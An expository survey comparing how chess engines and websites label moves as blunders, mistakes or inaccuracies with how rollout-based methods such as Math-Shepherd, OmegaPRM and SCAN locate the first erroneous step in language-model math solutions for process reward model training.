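| 13 | mistake | inaccuracy |
| 17 | blunder | inaccuracy |

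The last two rows show the same move, Black's rook to g6. Different runs of the analysis gave different evaluations, so the move got different labels.

The misreading affects published results. Kolasani and colleagues had language models play chess against an opponent that moves at random. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves, with another 8.7% classed as mistakes and 13.4% as inaccuracies. Under Lichess's thresholds, all those mistakes would be blunders, as would any inaccuracy that lowered the win percentage by 15 points or more, so the blunder rate would be between 40% and 53%.

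Hebbar and colleagues tested whether models that comment on chess moves can distinguish good moves from bad ones. They excluded 60 of their 325 positions because the move in each lost between 10 and 20 points, and human annotators often disagree with the engine about such moves, sometimes for sound practical reasons. Lichess would label all 60 moves as mistakes or blunders. If Hebbar and colleagues are right about the annotators, a competent human could dispute many of the errors that Lichess marks.

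Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained a program called Maia to predict the moves that people play, and a second network to predict when they will blunder. They use Stockfish evaluations to estimate a human player's chance of winning, and count a move as a blunder if it lowers that chance by at least 10 percentage points. Regan uses raw centipawns in *A Chess Firewall at Zero?* and sets the threshold at 150. He took it from a 2003 study of blindfold and rapid chess by Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst, where it was the lowest of four. Placing all of these on the current Lichess curve shows how far apart they are:

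| Rule | Blunder threshold | Centipawns a player must lose from an equal position |
|---|---|---|
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues | 10 points | 110 |
| Regan | 150 centipawns | 150 |
| Lichess | 15 points | 168 |
| Kolasani and colleagues, Hebbar and colleagues | 30 points | 376 |

The last rule does not count losing a bishop (worth about 300 centipawns) for nothing in an equal position as a blunder, because the drop is only about 25 points.

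A threshold in winning chances also misses some errors. A player whose chance is already below 15%, which on the Lichess curve means an evaluation below about −470, cannot lose another 15 points, so no move from there can count as a blunder, however bad it is. Lichess makes an exception for forced checkmates, which have no centipawn value. According to a participant in *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?* who read the code, allowing a forced checkmate counts as a blunder from any position better than −700, where the winning chance is about 7%. Value drops in reasoning miss errors in the same way on problems that the model rarely solves.

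### From single losses to playing strength

The simplest measure of how well someone played is average centipawn loss, which is the difference in value between the best move and the move played, averaged over all the player's moves. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, criticises this and other pawn-based measures for ignoring the value of the position in which a loss occurs. In *Sliding-Scale Problems*, Regan reports that the average loss rises steadily as the evaluation moves away from zero in either direction. A player can therefore get a worse average just by spending more moves in games already decided.

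Averaging losses in winning chances creates the opposite bias. Moves in a decided game barely change the winning chances, so they lower the average loss. According to the Lichess documentation, a long, lopsided endgame can raise a player's accuracy score, which the site calculates from these losses. Neither average is safe for comparing players whose games had very different evaluations.

Ismail instead measures losses in expected game points, where a win is worth one point, and adds them up over a game. In world championship games, Magnus Carlsen lost an average of 0.41 points per game by this measure, and William Steinitz, the first official champion, lost 1.3. The strongest engines had negative totals (−0.14 for Stockfish), which should be impossible if the evaluating engine plays perfectly. Ismail explains that these engines were stronger than the evaluating engine and sometimes found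 moves whose value it detected only after they had been played.

Ismail also objects that engine-based measures evaluate moves as if the opponent played like an engine. A move that the engine considers slightly inferior may pose problems that a human opponent fails to solve. His own score therefore combines the result of the game with the points that the player's moves lost. Across elite games, Bobby Fischer lost more points per game than Carlsen (0.75 against 0.66) but had the same overall score, apparently because his opponents made more errors.

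Regan's *intrinsic performance rating*, which builds on joint work with Guy Haworth, estimates a player's strength from the moves alone. As Regan (2024) explains in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess*, the model predicts how likely a player is to choose each legal move. If the best move has probability $p_1$ and another move is worse by $\delta_i$, the probability of that other move is

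$$p_i = p_1^{\,e^{(\delta_i/s)^c}}$$

The parameter $s$ describes how small a difference in value the player notices, and $c$ describes how consistently the player avoids large errors. A third parameter allows for moves that look better at first sight than they are. Suppose a position has only two sensible moves and $c = 1$. A player whose $s$ equals the difference in value between the moves will find the better one two times in three, and a player with half that $s$ will find it four times in five. Regan fits the parameters to someone's games, then uses a large set of tournament games between players of nearly equal rating to look up the rating they correspond to.

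Regan does not feed raw centipawns into this model. He charges each error according to where on the scale it happened, with a weight $\mu(x)$ that is 1 at equality and shrinks as either side gets further ahead:

$$\text{scaled loss} = \int_{v-e}^{v} \mu(x)\,dx$$

for an error of $e$ from a position worth $v$. If $\mu$ is proportional to the slope of the logistic curve, the integral is proportional to the loss in winning chances. When Regan first tried winning chances directly, they gave worse results than his own weighting. By 2018 they had become competitive, though he still did not find them compelling. The conversion that Lichess uses is a reasonable choice, then, but not clearly the best one for measuring skill.

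The same model gives an expected loss for each position, $\sum_i p_i \delta_i$, which Regan proposes as a measure of how challenging the position is. Subtracting this expected loss from the player's actual loss compares the chosen move with the typical move of a player at that level. The difference is the closest chess equivalent of a value drop in reasoning.

### Large errors on either side of equality

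In *A Chess Firewall at Zero?*, Regan studied how often players make large errors in nearly equal positions. His sample contained more than 1.15 million positions from 18,702 games played between 2010 and 2014, excluding the first eight turns of each game. The players ranged from beginners to world champions, and opponents had almost the same rating. Two engines, Stockfish 7 and Komodo 9.3, searched every position to a depth of at least 19 moves, counting both sides' moves.

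Players a tiny fraction of a pawn behind made errors of at least 150 centipawns more than twice as often as players a tiny fraction ahead. Among players rated 2600 and above (90,045 positions), those slightly behind made large errors six times as often. The difference appeared with both engines and was greatest for the strongest players and for errors that only a deep search reveals.

Players can't perceive exactly where the evaluation crosses zero, so they probably don't play very differently on either side of it. A reader of the essay suggested that players who are behind take more risks, which could explain a gradual increase in errors but not a jump at exactly zero. Regan thinks the cause is the engine's scale. At high depth, an engine evaluates many complicated positions as exactly 0.00 because neither side can avoid repeating moves without losing something. A player who is slightly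 ahead and makes a bad move can often still force such a repetition, so the engine records only a small loss. A player at or below zero doesn't have this protection, so the evaluation falls much further. If Regan is right, the jump should disappear in games that forbid repetition or rarely end in a draw. The essay does not test this prediction.

Converting to winning chances does not remove the asymmetry, because the logistic curve is symmetric and almost straight near zero. On the Lichess curve, a loss of 150 centipawns lowers winning chances by 13.5 percentage points when the evaluation starts at +10 centipawns and by 13.4 when it starts at −10. Regan's weighting is also symmetric. He considered adjusting his model separately for positions at or below zero, although he found the idea theoretically uncomfortable.

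Reasoning problems have no equivalent of a draw by repetition, so Regan's explanation gives no reason to expect the same jump in a model's value. But his data show that the rate of large drops can differ sixfold between two groups of decisions with almost identical starting values, and that the judge may cause the difference. Counting large drops is therefore a poor way to compare the quality of reasoning on easy and hard problems, where the starting values are much further apart. It is safer to compare steps with similar starting values, and to check how often large drops occur among those a reader accepts as correct.

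## Chess error labels tested by deeper search, other engines and solved endgames

A chess move can lose the game several turns before an engine's evaluation falls. The engine searches a limited number of plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side), then scores the positions it has reached, so nothing that happens later can affect the score. Hans Berliner named this the *horizon effect* in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and traced it to the interaction between the scoring function and the rule that ends the search.

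### How a loss disappears beyond the horizon

Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, retells Berliner's classic example in modern notation. A black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, another black pawn advances to c4 and traps it, so the bishop is lost either way. A program that searches three plies reasons as follows:

1. After 1.Bb3 c4, no third ply saves the bishop, so the program looks for something else.
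2. The pawn move 1.e5 attacks a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays level. Black does better with 1...dxe5, winning a pawn, and White then plays 2.Bb3.
3. That is the third ply, so the regular search stops. A *quiescence search* now follows up captures until the position is quiet. Black's threat to advance to c4 is not a capture, so this search ignores it.
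4. The final score shows White a pawn down with the bishop safe. That beats losing the bishop, so the program plays 1.e5.

One turn later the threat is still there, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to push it out of range again. Programs of the time could continue like this for five or six moves and turn a winning position into a hopeless one. In another of Friedel's positions, Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s instead sacrificed four pawns in a row to keep the rook and ended up with a draw. By 2020, engines found a forced mate in that position within a second or two.

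If such a program annotated a game, it would recommend these wasteful delaying moves and attribute the loss of the bishop to the wrong move. Suppose White puts a bishop on a bad square at move 20 and can then do nothing to stop Black from capturing it on move 24. The table gives invented evaluations, in pawns, after each of White's moves, for engines that search to different depths without a quiescence search.

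| White's move | 3 plies | 5 plies | 7 plies | 9 plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the losing move) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 22 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 23 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The five-ply engine reports a three-pawn drop at move 22, although that move was as good as any other. Every two extra plies shift the label one move earlier, so a nine-ply search correctly places the mistake at move 20. At an even depth, the change in value would appear after one of Black's moves, as if Black had improved a level position by playing well.

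A quiescence search shows the drop one ply earlier here, because it finds the capture as soon as the regular search ends with Black to move. Its main purpose is to avoid scoring a position halfway through an exchange. Without it, a one-ply search might take a defended rook with the queen and count the gain of the rook but not the loss of the queen. Early programmers also extended promising lines by two plies, which exposed threats that took one move to carry out but not those that took two. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, extra search after checks also helps, but in 1992 the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called the horizon effect an unresolved defect.

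Programs that annotate whole games often start at the last position and work backwards, keeping earlier results in memory. When the five-ply engine searches from the position after move 21, it can reach the position after move 22 and reuse its stored score of −3. If White's moves were forced, perhaps by a series of checks, this carries the drop back to move 20. Otherwise, the engine must also refute each of White's other legal moves, and the score stays at 0 if even one of them seems to save the bishop.

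Language-model rollouts run to a final answer, so they have no search horizon unless a token limit cuts them off. When the estimated value drops later than the error, it is often because the model could still have repaired the error until then.

### The same move at different depths

In the 2008 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik captured a knight's-reach pawn on d4 that Viswanathan Anand had left as a trap.

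*Depth of Satisficing* reports that Stockfish rates the capture, 29.Nxd4, as good at depths 9 to 14. At depth 15, the engine finds a black knight move five turns later that makes one of Black's pawns unstoppable. Kramnik, playing White, had also missed that move and resigned when Black played it. An analysis that stopped at depth 12 would not mark move 29 as an error. A much shallower one would show the collapse in White's evaluation only around move 34, when White was answering a check.

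Biswas and Regan, in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, measured how much moves change in this way. They had Stockfish value the legal moves at every depth from 1 to 19, and cleared its memory before each position so that no results carried over. Let $\delta_{i,d}$ be how far move $i$ falls short of the best move at depth $d$, scaled so that differences count for less when one side is far ahead. The *swing* of the move is

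$$\mathrm{sw}(m_i) = \sum_{d=1}^{19} (\delta_{i,d} - \delta_{i,19})$$

A move that looks 0.3 worse than the best move at each of the first ten depths, and is best at every later depth, has a swing of 3. A trap has a negative swing because it looks good at shallow depths and bad at deeper ones.

Biswas and Regan then counted how often players chose the engine's best move. They used tournament games from 2006 to 2009 between players of nearly equal rating, and all 900 games of the 2013 World Blitz Championship, whose players had an average rating of 2611 but only about three minutes each per game. These percentages follow from their counts:

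| Swing of the best move | Players rated 2200 | Players rated 2700 | World Blitz players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 62% | 72% | 60% |
| 1 to 2 | 35% | 45% | 32% |
| 2 to 3 | 28% | 35% | 26% |
| 3 to 4 | 24% | 33% | 21% |
| Highest band | 21% | 29% | 18% |

Even elite players usually miss a best move that an engine recognizes only when it searches deeply. A shallow engine search also misses the move, and would label it an error when one of the few players who find it plays it.

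Stronger players' errors take deeper search to expose. *Depth of Satisficing* analyzes more than 1.08 million moves with the engines Stockfish 6 and Komodo 9. On average, the mistakes players made look better than the correct moves at low search depths. The depth at which the correct moves start to look better rises steadily with rating, from near zero for novices to just above 10 for the best players. A search to a fixed shallow depth will therefore miss more of a grandmaster's errors than a beginner's.

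Shallow labels can also depend on details of the engine's code. In *A Chess Firewall at Zero?*, Regan found that Stockfish 7 produced odd blunder counts at depth 5. Changing one line of code that made the engine discard moves too early removed most of the anomaly, although the counts stayed higher than Komodo's.

Having a shallow search choose a move and a deep search score it avoids comparing scores from different depths. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to estimate what a player gains by thinking. According to the article *Science of Chess*, the study took the moves Stockfish chose at depths 1 and 15 and scored both at depth 15. In one position, the shallow choice leaves the game about even, while the deeper one gives Black a small advantage. In another, both searches capture the same knight,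 so further thought gains nothing.

### Crafty and the world champions

The best-known dispute about engine labels concerns an engine that was weaker than the players it evaluated. Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, compared fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Kramnik, by the moves they played in title matches. They used the engine Crafty, modified to search to a fixed depth of 12 plies. Over more than 37,000 positions, they averaged the difference between Crafty's values for its preferred move and the move played. José Raúl Capablanca had the lowest average loss, though he tended to play simpler positions. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would do in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

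Crafty's rating was about 2620, well below that of several champions. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the method measures who plays most like Crafty. The modified Crafty would get a perfect score by definition, and much stronger engines would do worse because they would choose different moves more often. Crafty counts Bobby Fischer's rook capture against Bent Larsen as a 0.41-pawn error, although Riis says it is the only clear win. It counts Garry Kasparov's crushing bishop move against Nigel Short as an error of more than two pawns and does not rank it among its top twenty moves. From an equal position, Lichess would label a loss of that size a blunder.

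Guid and Bratko replied, in a letter published alongside Riis's critique, that a weak judge can still rank players correctly. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability $p$, the engine finds it with probability $p_c$, and each position has $n$ inferior moves that are equally tempting. If the player and the engine err independently, they agree with probability

$$p' = p\,p_c + \frac{(1-p)(1-p_c)}{n}$$

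With $p_c$ = 0.7 and $n$ = 10, players who find 90%, 80% and 70% of the best moves get scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. These scores are far too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the player who is as strong as the engine gains no advantage. The ranking is correct whenever $p_c$ exceeds $1/(n+1)$, the accuracy of random guessing.

The same assumptions have much worse consequences for individual moves. The engine disagrees with the 90% player on 36.7% of moves. In 27% of all positions, the player found the best move and the engine did not, so about three quarters of the moves it marks as this player's errors are correct. For the 70% player, 42% of the marked moves are correct. Averages can still be useful despite these errors, but locating a mistake requires the individual labels.

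The ranking argument also depends on errors being independent, and Riis's examples call that into question. If a player's best moves are unusually deep, the engine will miss them more often. Suppose it finds the best move in only 60% of the positions that the 90% player faces, but in 80% of those that the 80% player faces. The weaker player then scores 64.4% and the stronger player 54.4%.

Guid, Perez and Bratko tested in 2008 whether this happened to the champions. A later article, *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, summarises that study and a 2011 follow-up. Guid and his colleagues repeated the analysis with Crafty at depths from 2 to 12 plies, drawing 100 samples of 500 positions. Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth. They then compared him with Max Euwe, Steinitz and a control group of other players, using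 the stronger engines Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. The order was the same with every engine at every depth.

The choice of engine did affect the ranking of players with similar scores. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov ahead of Kasparov at all depths, while Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov ahead. Fischer also did significantly better under Rybka 3. Riis had defended the moves of Kasparov and Fischer, so his objection seems to have been partly right, even though the top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same.

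The size of a loss is less stable than the ranking. Guid and Bratko note that an engine's evaluation of a won position tends to keep rising as it searches deeper, which can increase the measured loss from the same inferior move. They also had ten engine versions search one position from a 1914 game to 12 plies. The evaluations ranged from −0.35 to +0.20, and two successive versions of Deep Shredder gave −0.35 and 0.00. On the Lichess curve, the full range is about five percentage points, so the difference between engines alone is large enough to count as an "inaccuracy".

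*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) uses two engines for the two tasks that Crafty had to do alone. An engine about as strong as the players supplies moves for comparison, and a much stronger engine evaluates both those moves and the players' own. In more than 100,000 moves by professionals, departures from the weaker engine's choice did not necessarily mean worse play. Fast decisions departed from it more often but were associated with better performance, so disagreement with an engine of similar strength is not good evidence of a mistake.

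### Positions that more search does not solve

Strittmatter and colleagues also point out that even the best engines cannot determine the optimal move in most positions. In some, the difficulty comes from a *fortress*, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break however much extra material it has, rather than from a hidden tactic. A reader commenting on Friedel's article gives an example in which White gives up material to reach a fortress, and says that most engines fail to detect that Black cannot win.

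Searching a few plies deeper does not help much here, because Black is still far ahead in material at the end of every line, so the evaluation stays high. If Black had a win earlier and then allowed the fortress, the evaluation may not drop at that move. It might drop much later, when Black gives back some material in a position that has long been a draw.

### Exact answers from tablebases

Tablebases remove the search horizon for positions with few pieces. Programmers build them by working backwards from checkmates and other finished positions to the positions that lead to them. The finished table gives the outcome of each position under perfect play, no matter how many moves away that outcome is.

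Anderson and colleagues chose tablebases because engine scores would mix human mistakes with peculiarities of the engine. An engine may score one move higher than another even when both lead to the same result, under perfect play and in typical games, so calling the lower-scored move an error would be hard to justify. They therefore used only positions with at most six pieces, which gave them 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by strong tournament players.

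With every legal move labelled, Anderson and colleagues could also measure how dangerous a position is. The *blunder potential* $\beta$ is the share of legal moves that are blunders, or equivalently the chance that a random move would be one. They found that a simple formula approximately predicts how often people blunder:

$$\text{blunder rate} = \frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}$$

Here $c$ is how many times more likely a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. It is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. If half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives error rates of about 6% and 1%. If nine in ten are blunders, the rates rise to about 38% and 8%.

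The difficulty of the position affected the error rate more than the player's skill did. Among amateurs, adding 0.2 to the blunder potential raised the error rate more than an extra 600 rating points lowered it. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. In a few common positions, stronger players even blundered more often than weaker ones, although the player to move had a forced win and could not lose. Even with perfect labels, the number of errors is therefore a poor measure of skill unless one accounts for the difficulty of the decisions.

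Tablebases can also test the engines. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions and then improves its choice by searching. They ran it on 20.7 million endgame positions with three or four pieces and counted a mistake only when its move changed the result under perfect play. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

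| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, early in training | 2,062,448 (10.0%) | 171,949 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

Training and search each greatly reduce mistakes, and together they leave about one in 29,000 positions. But more search can make a decision worse before making it better. In one position, the strong network's first choice is a winning pawn move. But with searches of up to 1,600 simulations, the engine chooses a king move that only draws, because the network overrates the resulting position. From 2,700 simulations on, the engine plays the winning move again. In another position, it needs about 12,000 simulations to find a win.

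Engines of different designs make mistakes in different positions. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines on positions with three to five pieces, at first without search. Stockfish erred in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. In drawn endings of queen against rook, Stockfish erred 9.6% of the time and Leela 4.6%, but in winning endings of queen and bishop against pawn, Stockfish erred 0.4% of the time and Leela 1.1%.

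Some of the errors would surprise a human player. In endings with a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of Stockfish's failures to keep a win came in positions where the pawn was under attack. Searching only 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in the four sets of endings that Sadmine and colleagues retested. Chess websites search far more positions, so these error rates do not apply directly to their labels. The rates also do not measure how often engines err in the middle of a game, where no exact answers exist to test them against.

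### What reasoning traces lack

Rocky64's *Eight-piece tablebases* reports that complete tablebases cover every position with up to seven pieces and that programmers are working on eight. Mathematics problems often have an answer key, but it gives only the final result. No table lists the exact value of every prefix for a given model, and even an exact value would not show whether a step is true.

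Each chess position also has a fixed list of legal moves, so Anderson and colleagues can calculate its blunder potential, the share of those moves that are blunders. A language model can write its next step in countless ways, many differing only in wording, so researchers cannot count the share that would be mistakes.

Chess engines are far stronger than the people whose moves they evaluate. Regan lists Stockfish 16 at a rating of 3544, against about 2800 for a world championship contender. If those ratings are directly comparable, the difference predicts a score of almost 99% for the engine. A stronger engine gives a better estimate of the same perfect-play result, whereas a stronger completer changes the quantity being estimated. The most relevant completer for explaining why a particular model failed is that model itself, weaknesses included.

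## Rollout values compared with errors marked by people in mathematics

Researchers have checked the labels that rollouts produce against the first false step that people mark in a mathematical solution. The labels usually match people's marks on single steps of grade-school arithmetic, but on whole solutions, rollouts often pick a different step. Whether that step comes too early or too late depends largely on how well the completer handles the problem.

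### Rollouts after every step

*Math-Shepherd*, an early labelling method of this kind, counts a step as good if at least one of eight rollouts from that step reaches the known answer. Wang and colleagues applied this rule to every step of about 440,000 model-written solutions.

One check of the method used 160 steps from GSM8K that were labelled by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, the automatic labels matched the hand labels on 86% of the steps. Older methods that compare a step with reference solutions reached between 61% and 76%. Locating a mistake requires more than good labels on average, because one wrong label can move the *flag*, the first step that a method marks as bad. If labelling errors were independent, all the labels in a five-step solution would be right 0.86⁵ ≈ 47% of the time.

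Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues used more than four rollouts, apparently because more false steps received good labels. A step is labeled good if even one rollout succeeds, so each extra rollout gives the completer another chance to repair a false step. The table shows the trade-off for a false step that the completer repairs 10% of the time and a sound step from which it succeeds 30% of the time.

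| Rollouts | Chance that the false step gets a good label | Chance that the sound step gets a bad label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 24% |
| 8 | 57% | 6% |
| 16 | 81% | 0.3% |

With unlimited rollouts, the rule would mark a step as bad only if its value were exactly zero.

Larger completers produced better labels. Wang and colleagues also found that a completer's labels matched the human labels much less closely when they removed the questions behind the 160 steps from its training data. They concluded that completers should be trained on the questions in advance. But a step's correctness does not depend on the completer's training, so the labels must partly reflect that training.

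### A binary search for the first failure

Running rollouts after every step takes a lot of compute. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduce the amount needed by using a binary search for the first step after which no rollout succeeds. The search is part of an algorithm they call OmegaPRM.

Suppose an eight-step trace ends in a wrong answer, and eight rollouts after each step would give the counts below. The counts for steps 4, 6 and 7 correspond to an illustration by Luo and colleagues, and the others are invented.

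| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 8 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

1. The search begins at the midpoint, step 4. Two rollouts succeed, so steps 1 to 4 count as sound and the search moves to the second half.
2. After step 6, four rollouts succeed. Only steps 7 and 8 are left.
3. After step 7, none succeed, so step 7 gets the flag.

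This takes 24 rollouts, while testing steps 1 to 7 in turn would take 56. The saving is larger for longer traces, because doubling the number of steps adds only one test.

The search is valid if there are "no false positives or negatives", as Luo and colleagues put it. At least one rollout must succeed from every prefix that ends before the first error, and none may succeed from any prefix that contains it. The results then form a run of successes followed by a run of failures, and the search finds the boundary between them.

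The trace in the table violates this assumption. A scan from the beginning would stop at step 3, which the binary search never tests. The two methods flag steps that are four apart, even though they use the same rule and the same rollouts. Step 3 might be a false claim that step 4 withdraws, or a correct step after which eight rollouts happened to fail. The binary search can also miss a repairable error in the first half, because a single success after step 4 rules out the steps before it.

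OmegaPRM takes falls in value into account when it chooses which traces to search. It prioritizes wrong answers that began from a high-value prefix, where value has the furthest to fall, because the model should have been able to avoid those mistakes. Once it has chosen a trace, however, the search checks only whether any rollout succeeds.

### Early and late flags

In *SCAN*, the most direct test of these labels, Ding, Shi and colleagues applied the first-failure rule to the solutions in ProcessBench. Their four completers were two general Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen models specialised in mathematics, with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each completer attempted every problem 16 times from scratch to measure its *solve rate* on that problem, then ran eight rollouts per step. Ding and colleagues compared the first step that had no successful rollout with the first step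 that human experts had marked as false. They counted a solution as error-free if every step had at least one success.

By their measure, 56.2% of the larger Llama model's labels were wrong, as were 51.8% of the larger Qwen model's. Answering "no error" every time would be wrong for 65% of ProcessBench solutions, since 2,221 of the 3,400 contain a false step. If the two error rates cover the whole benchmark, rollouts do better than that, but not by much.

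Some flags came before the real error. These *early flags* were mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved, because a weak completer can easily fail eight times in a row from a sound prefix. If the value is 0.1 throughout, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five sound steps gets flagged is 94%. If the value is 0.5, that chance is only 2%. More rollouts would help when the value is 0.1, but not when the completer cannot solve the problem at all.

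*Late flags* come after the real error. Ding and colleagues attribute them to repair, in which the completer at first corrects the false step and stops succeeding only when later errors have accumulated. The Qwen model's results fit this explanation, because its late flags were concentrated on problems it usually solved. The weaker Llama model's late flags were spread more evenly.

Exact matches were most common on problems with a high solve rate, possibly because solutions to easy problems are more often free of errors. A completer that succeeds from every prefix labels those solutions correctly without having to locate an error.

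Ding and colleagues also looked at flawed solutions to problems with a solve rate of at least 75%. When a completer flagged a step other than the real error in these solutions, the flagged step was usually close to the error, and more often after it than before it. Someone using a flagged step to correct a solution should therefore also read the steps before it.

### Late flags and the horizon effect

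A late flag resembles the horizon effect in chess, but it occurs because rollouts can repair a mistake, whereas the horizon effect occurs because a search stops too early. More computation therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. In the chess example of a doomed bishop, each deeper search moved the label closer to the losing move. Extra rollouts can only leave the first step without a success where it is or move it later, because they can turn a step with no successes into a step with some, but never the reverse.

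A step's label can depend on which model completes the solution, so a second completer can be used to check it. *Athena* (2025) keeps a step only if a weak and a strong completer give it the same label, and reports a significant improvement in label quality. This filter removes correct steps from which only the weak completer fails, and incorrect steps from which only the strong completer recovers. If both completers can recover from an error, they both label the step correct, and the filter keeps the wrong label.

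### Three corrections

Ding and colleagues first leave out problems with a low solve rate, where early flags are common. They then soften the labels just before each flag, because the real error is often there. A step up to two places before the flag gets the label

$$\min\left(\frac{V_t}{\text{solve rate}},\, 1\right)$$

instead of a full mark for correctness. Suppose one completer solves a problem 80% of the time and has a value of 0.2 just before the flag. The label is 0.25. A weaker completer with a solve rate of 40% and a value of 0.1 gives the same label, so the division makes completers of different strength comparable. The flag itself does not move.

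With these changes, the share of wrong labels fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen. Part of the improvement probably comes from leaving out hard problems rather than from locating errors better. The cleaned labels were also more useful for training. When a large judge model filtered both sets of labels, a reward model trained on the cleaned set reached an F1 of 60.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 52.5 for one trained on the other set.

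The solve rate is the completer's value at the start of the problem, so the ratio in the formula is $V_t/V_0$. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to place the flag. Its method, EpicPRM, flags the first step after which the value is at most half the starting value. EpicPRM can therefore flag a false step that the completer often repairs, provided the step lowers the value enough.

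Sun, Du and colleagues chose the cutoff of one half using 1,000 steps from the human-labelled dataset of Lightman and colleagues. Some steps that people had marked as wrong still had successful rollouts, and the proportion of correct steps grew with the share of rollouts that succeeded. Sun, Du and colleagues say that any cutoff between 0 and 1 would separate correct from incorrect steps better than the zero rule. They evaluated the cutoffs on the same steps they used to choose one, which provides weaker evidence than a test on new steps.

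EpicPRM also weights rollouts based on how probable the completer found each one when it calculates the share that succeed. This is harder to justify, because sampling already produces rollouts in proportion to their probability. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that the unweighted share has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate.

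EpicPRM also starts its binary search earlier in the trace when the problem is hard. In 22,000 failed solutions, Sun, Du and colleagues found that the first error tended to come earlier on harder problems, and they suggest that people's mistakes follow a similar pattern. The early flags in *SCAN* suggest another possible explanation. If rollouts were used to locate those errors, the completer's weakness on hard problems would make the first error appear to come earlier even if it did not.

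Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, try to stop counting rollouts that succeed by repairing a mistake. A language model reads every successful rollout and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. As before, a step is labelled bad if no successful rollouts remain.

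They produced the rollouts with seven Qwen models and compared the resulting labels with human ones from the same dataset. The table gives the range within each group of models, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge.

| Models producing the rollouts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialised in mathematics | 65–67% | 67–69% | 65–70 | 72–73 |
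| Three general models | 61–63% | 67–68% | 52–55 | 68–69 |

The general models gained the most, which suggests that explicit repairs had distorted more of their labels. About three in ten labels are still wrong after the correction. A label can still be wrong when the completer fails from a sound step, or when rollouts work around a false claim without mentioning it. Judging whether one step corrects another requires reading the text, so the improvement does not come from better value estimates.

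Xie and colleagues give an example in which a solution wrongly treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A reward model trained on the original labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and one trained on the corrected labels scored it 42.6. On ProcessBench, correcting the labels raised the average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3, and it rose to 57.4 when the reward model also revised labels that differed strongly from its own predictions.

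### Which methods use a drop

Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM, SCAN and the method of Xie and colleagues all mark an error where rollouts stop reaching the correct answer. They do not compare the value with earlier values, so the step they mark is close to the point after which the model can no longer recover. EpicPRM does measure a drop, but from the start of the trace rather than from the previous step.

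*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* gives a reason for measuring changes in value from the start of the trace. On one trace, the estimated value fell from 0.89 to 0.19, although no single step showed a statistically clear change. The average change per step was about −0.05, and reliably detecting a change that small takes roughly 1,600 rollouts before the step and as many after it. Across three models and five benchmarks, using 16 rollouts before and after each step established only 2.3% to 24% of the step-to-step changes.

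The method proposed there flags the first step at which the value is clearly below a set fraction of the starting value. The total fall is easier to detect than a drop at a single step, but the flagged step may have contributed little to it. Suppose the starting value is 0.9 and the limit is 70% of that, or 0.63. The value could slide to 0.65 over several steps, and the method would then flag a step that lowered it to 0.62. Waiting for statistical confidence can delay the flag further.

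Other methods compare each step with the one before. *AutoPSV* (2024) looks for sharp relative falls in a trained verifier's confidence, without using rollouts for each step. Among cutoffs between 50% and 90%, stricter ones detected calculation errors more precisely. *GenPRM* (2025) divides the value after a step by the value before it, because many steps with successful rollouts turned out to be wrong. Requiring every good step to raise the value worked poorly, which is unsurprising because values also fall at sound steps.

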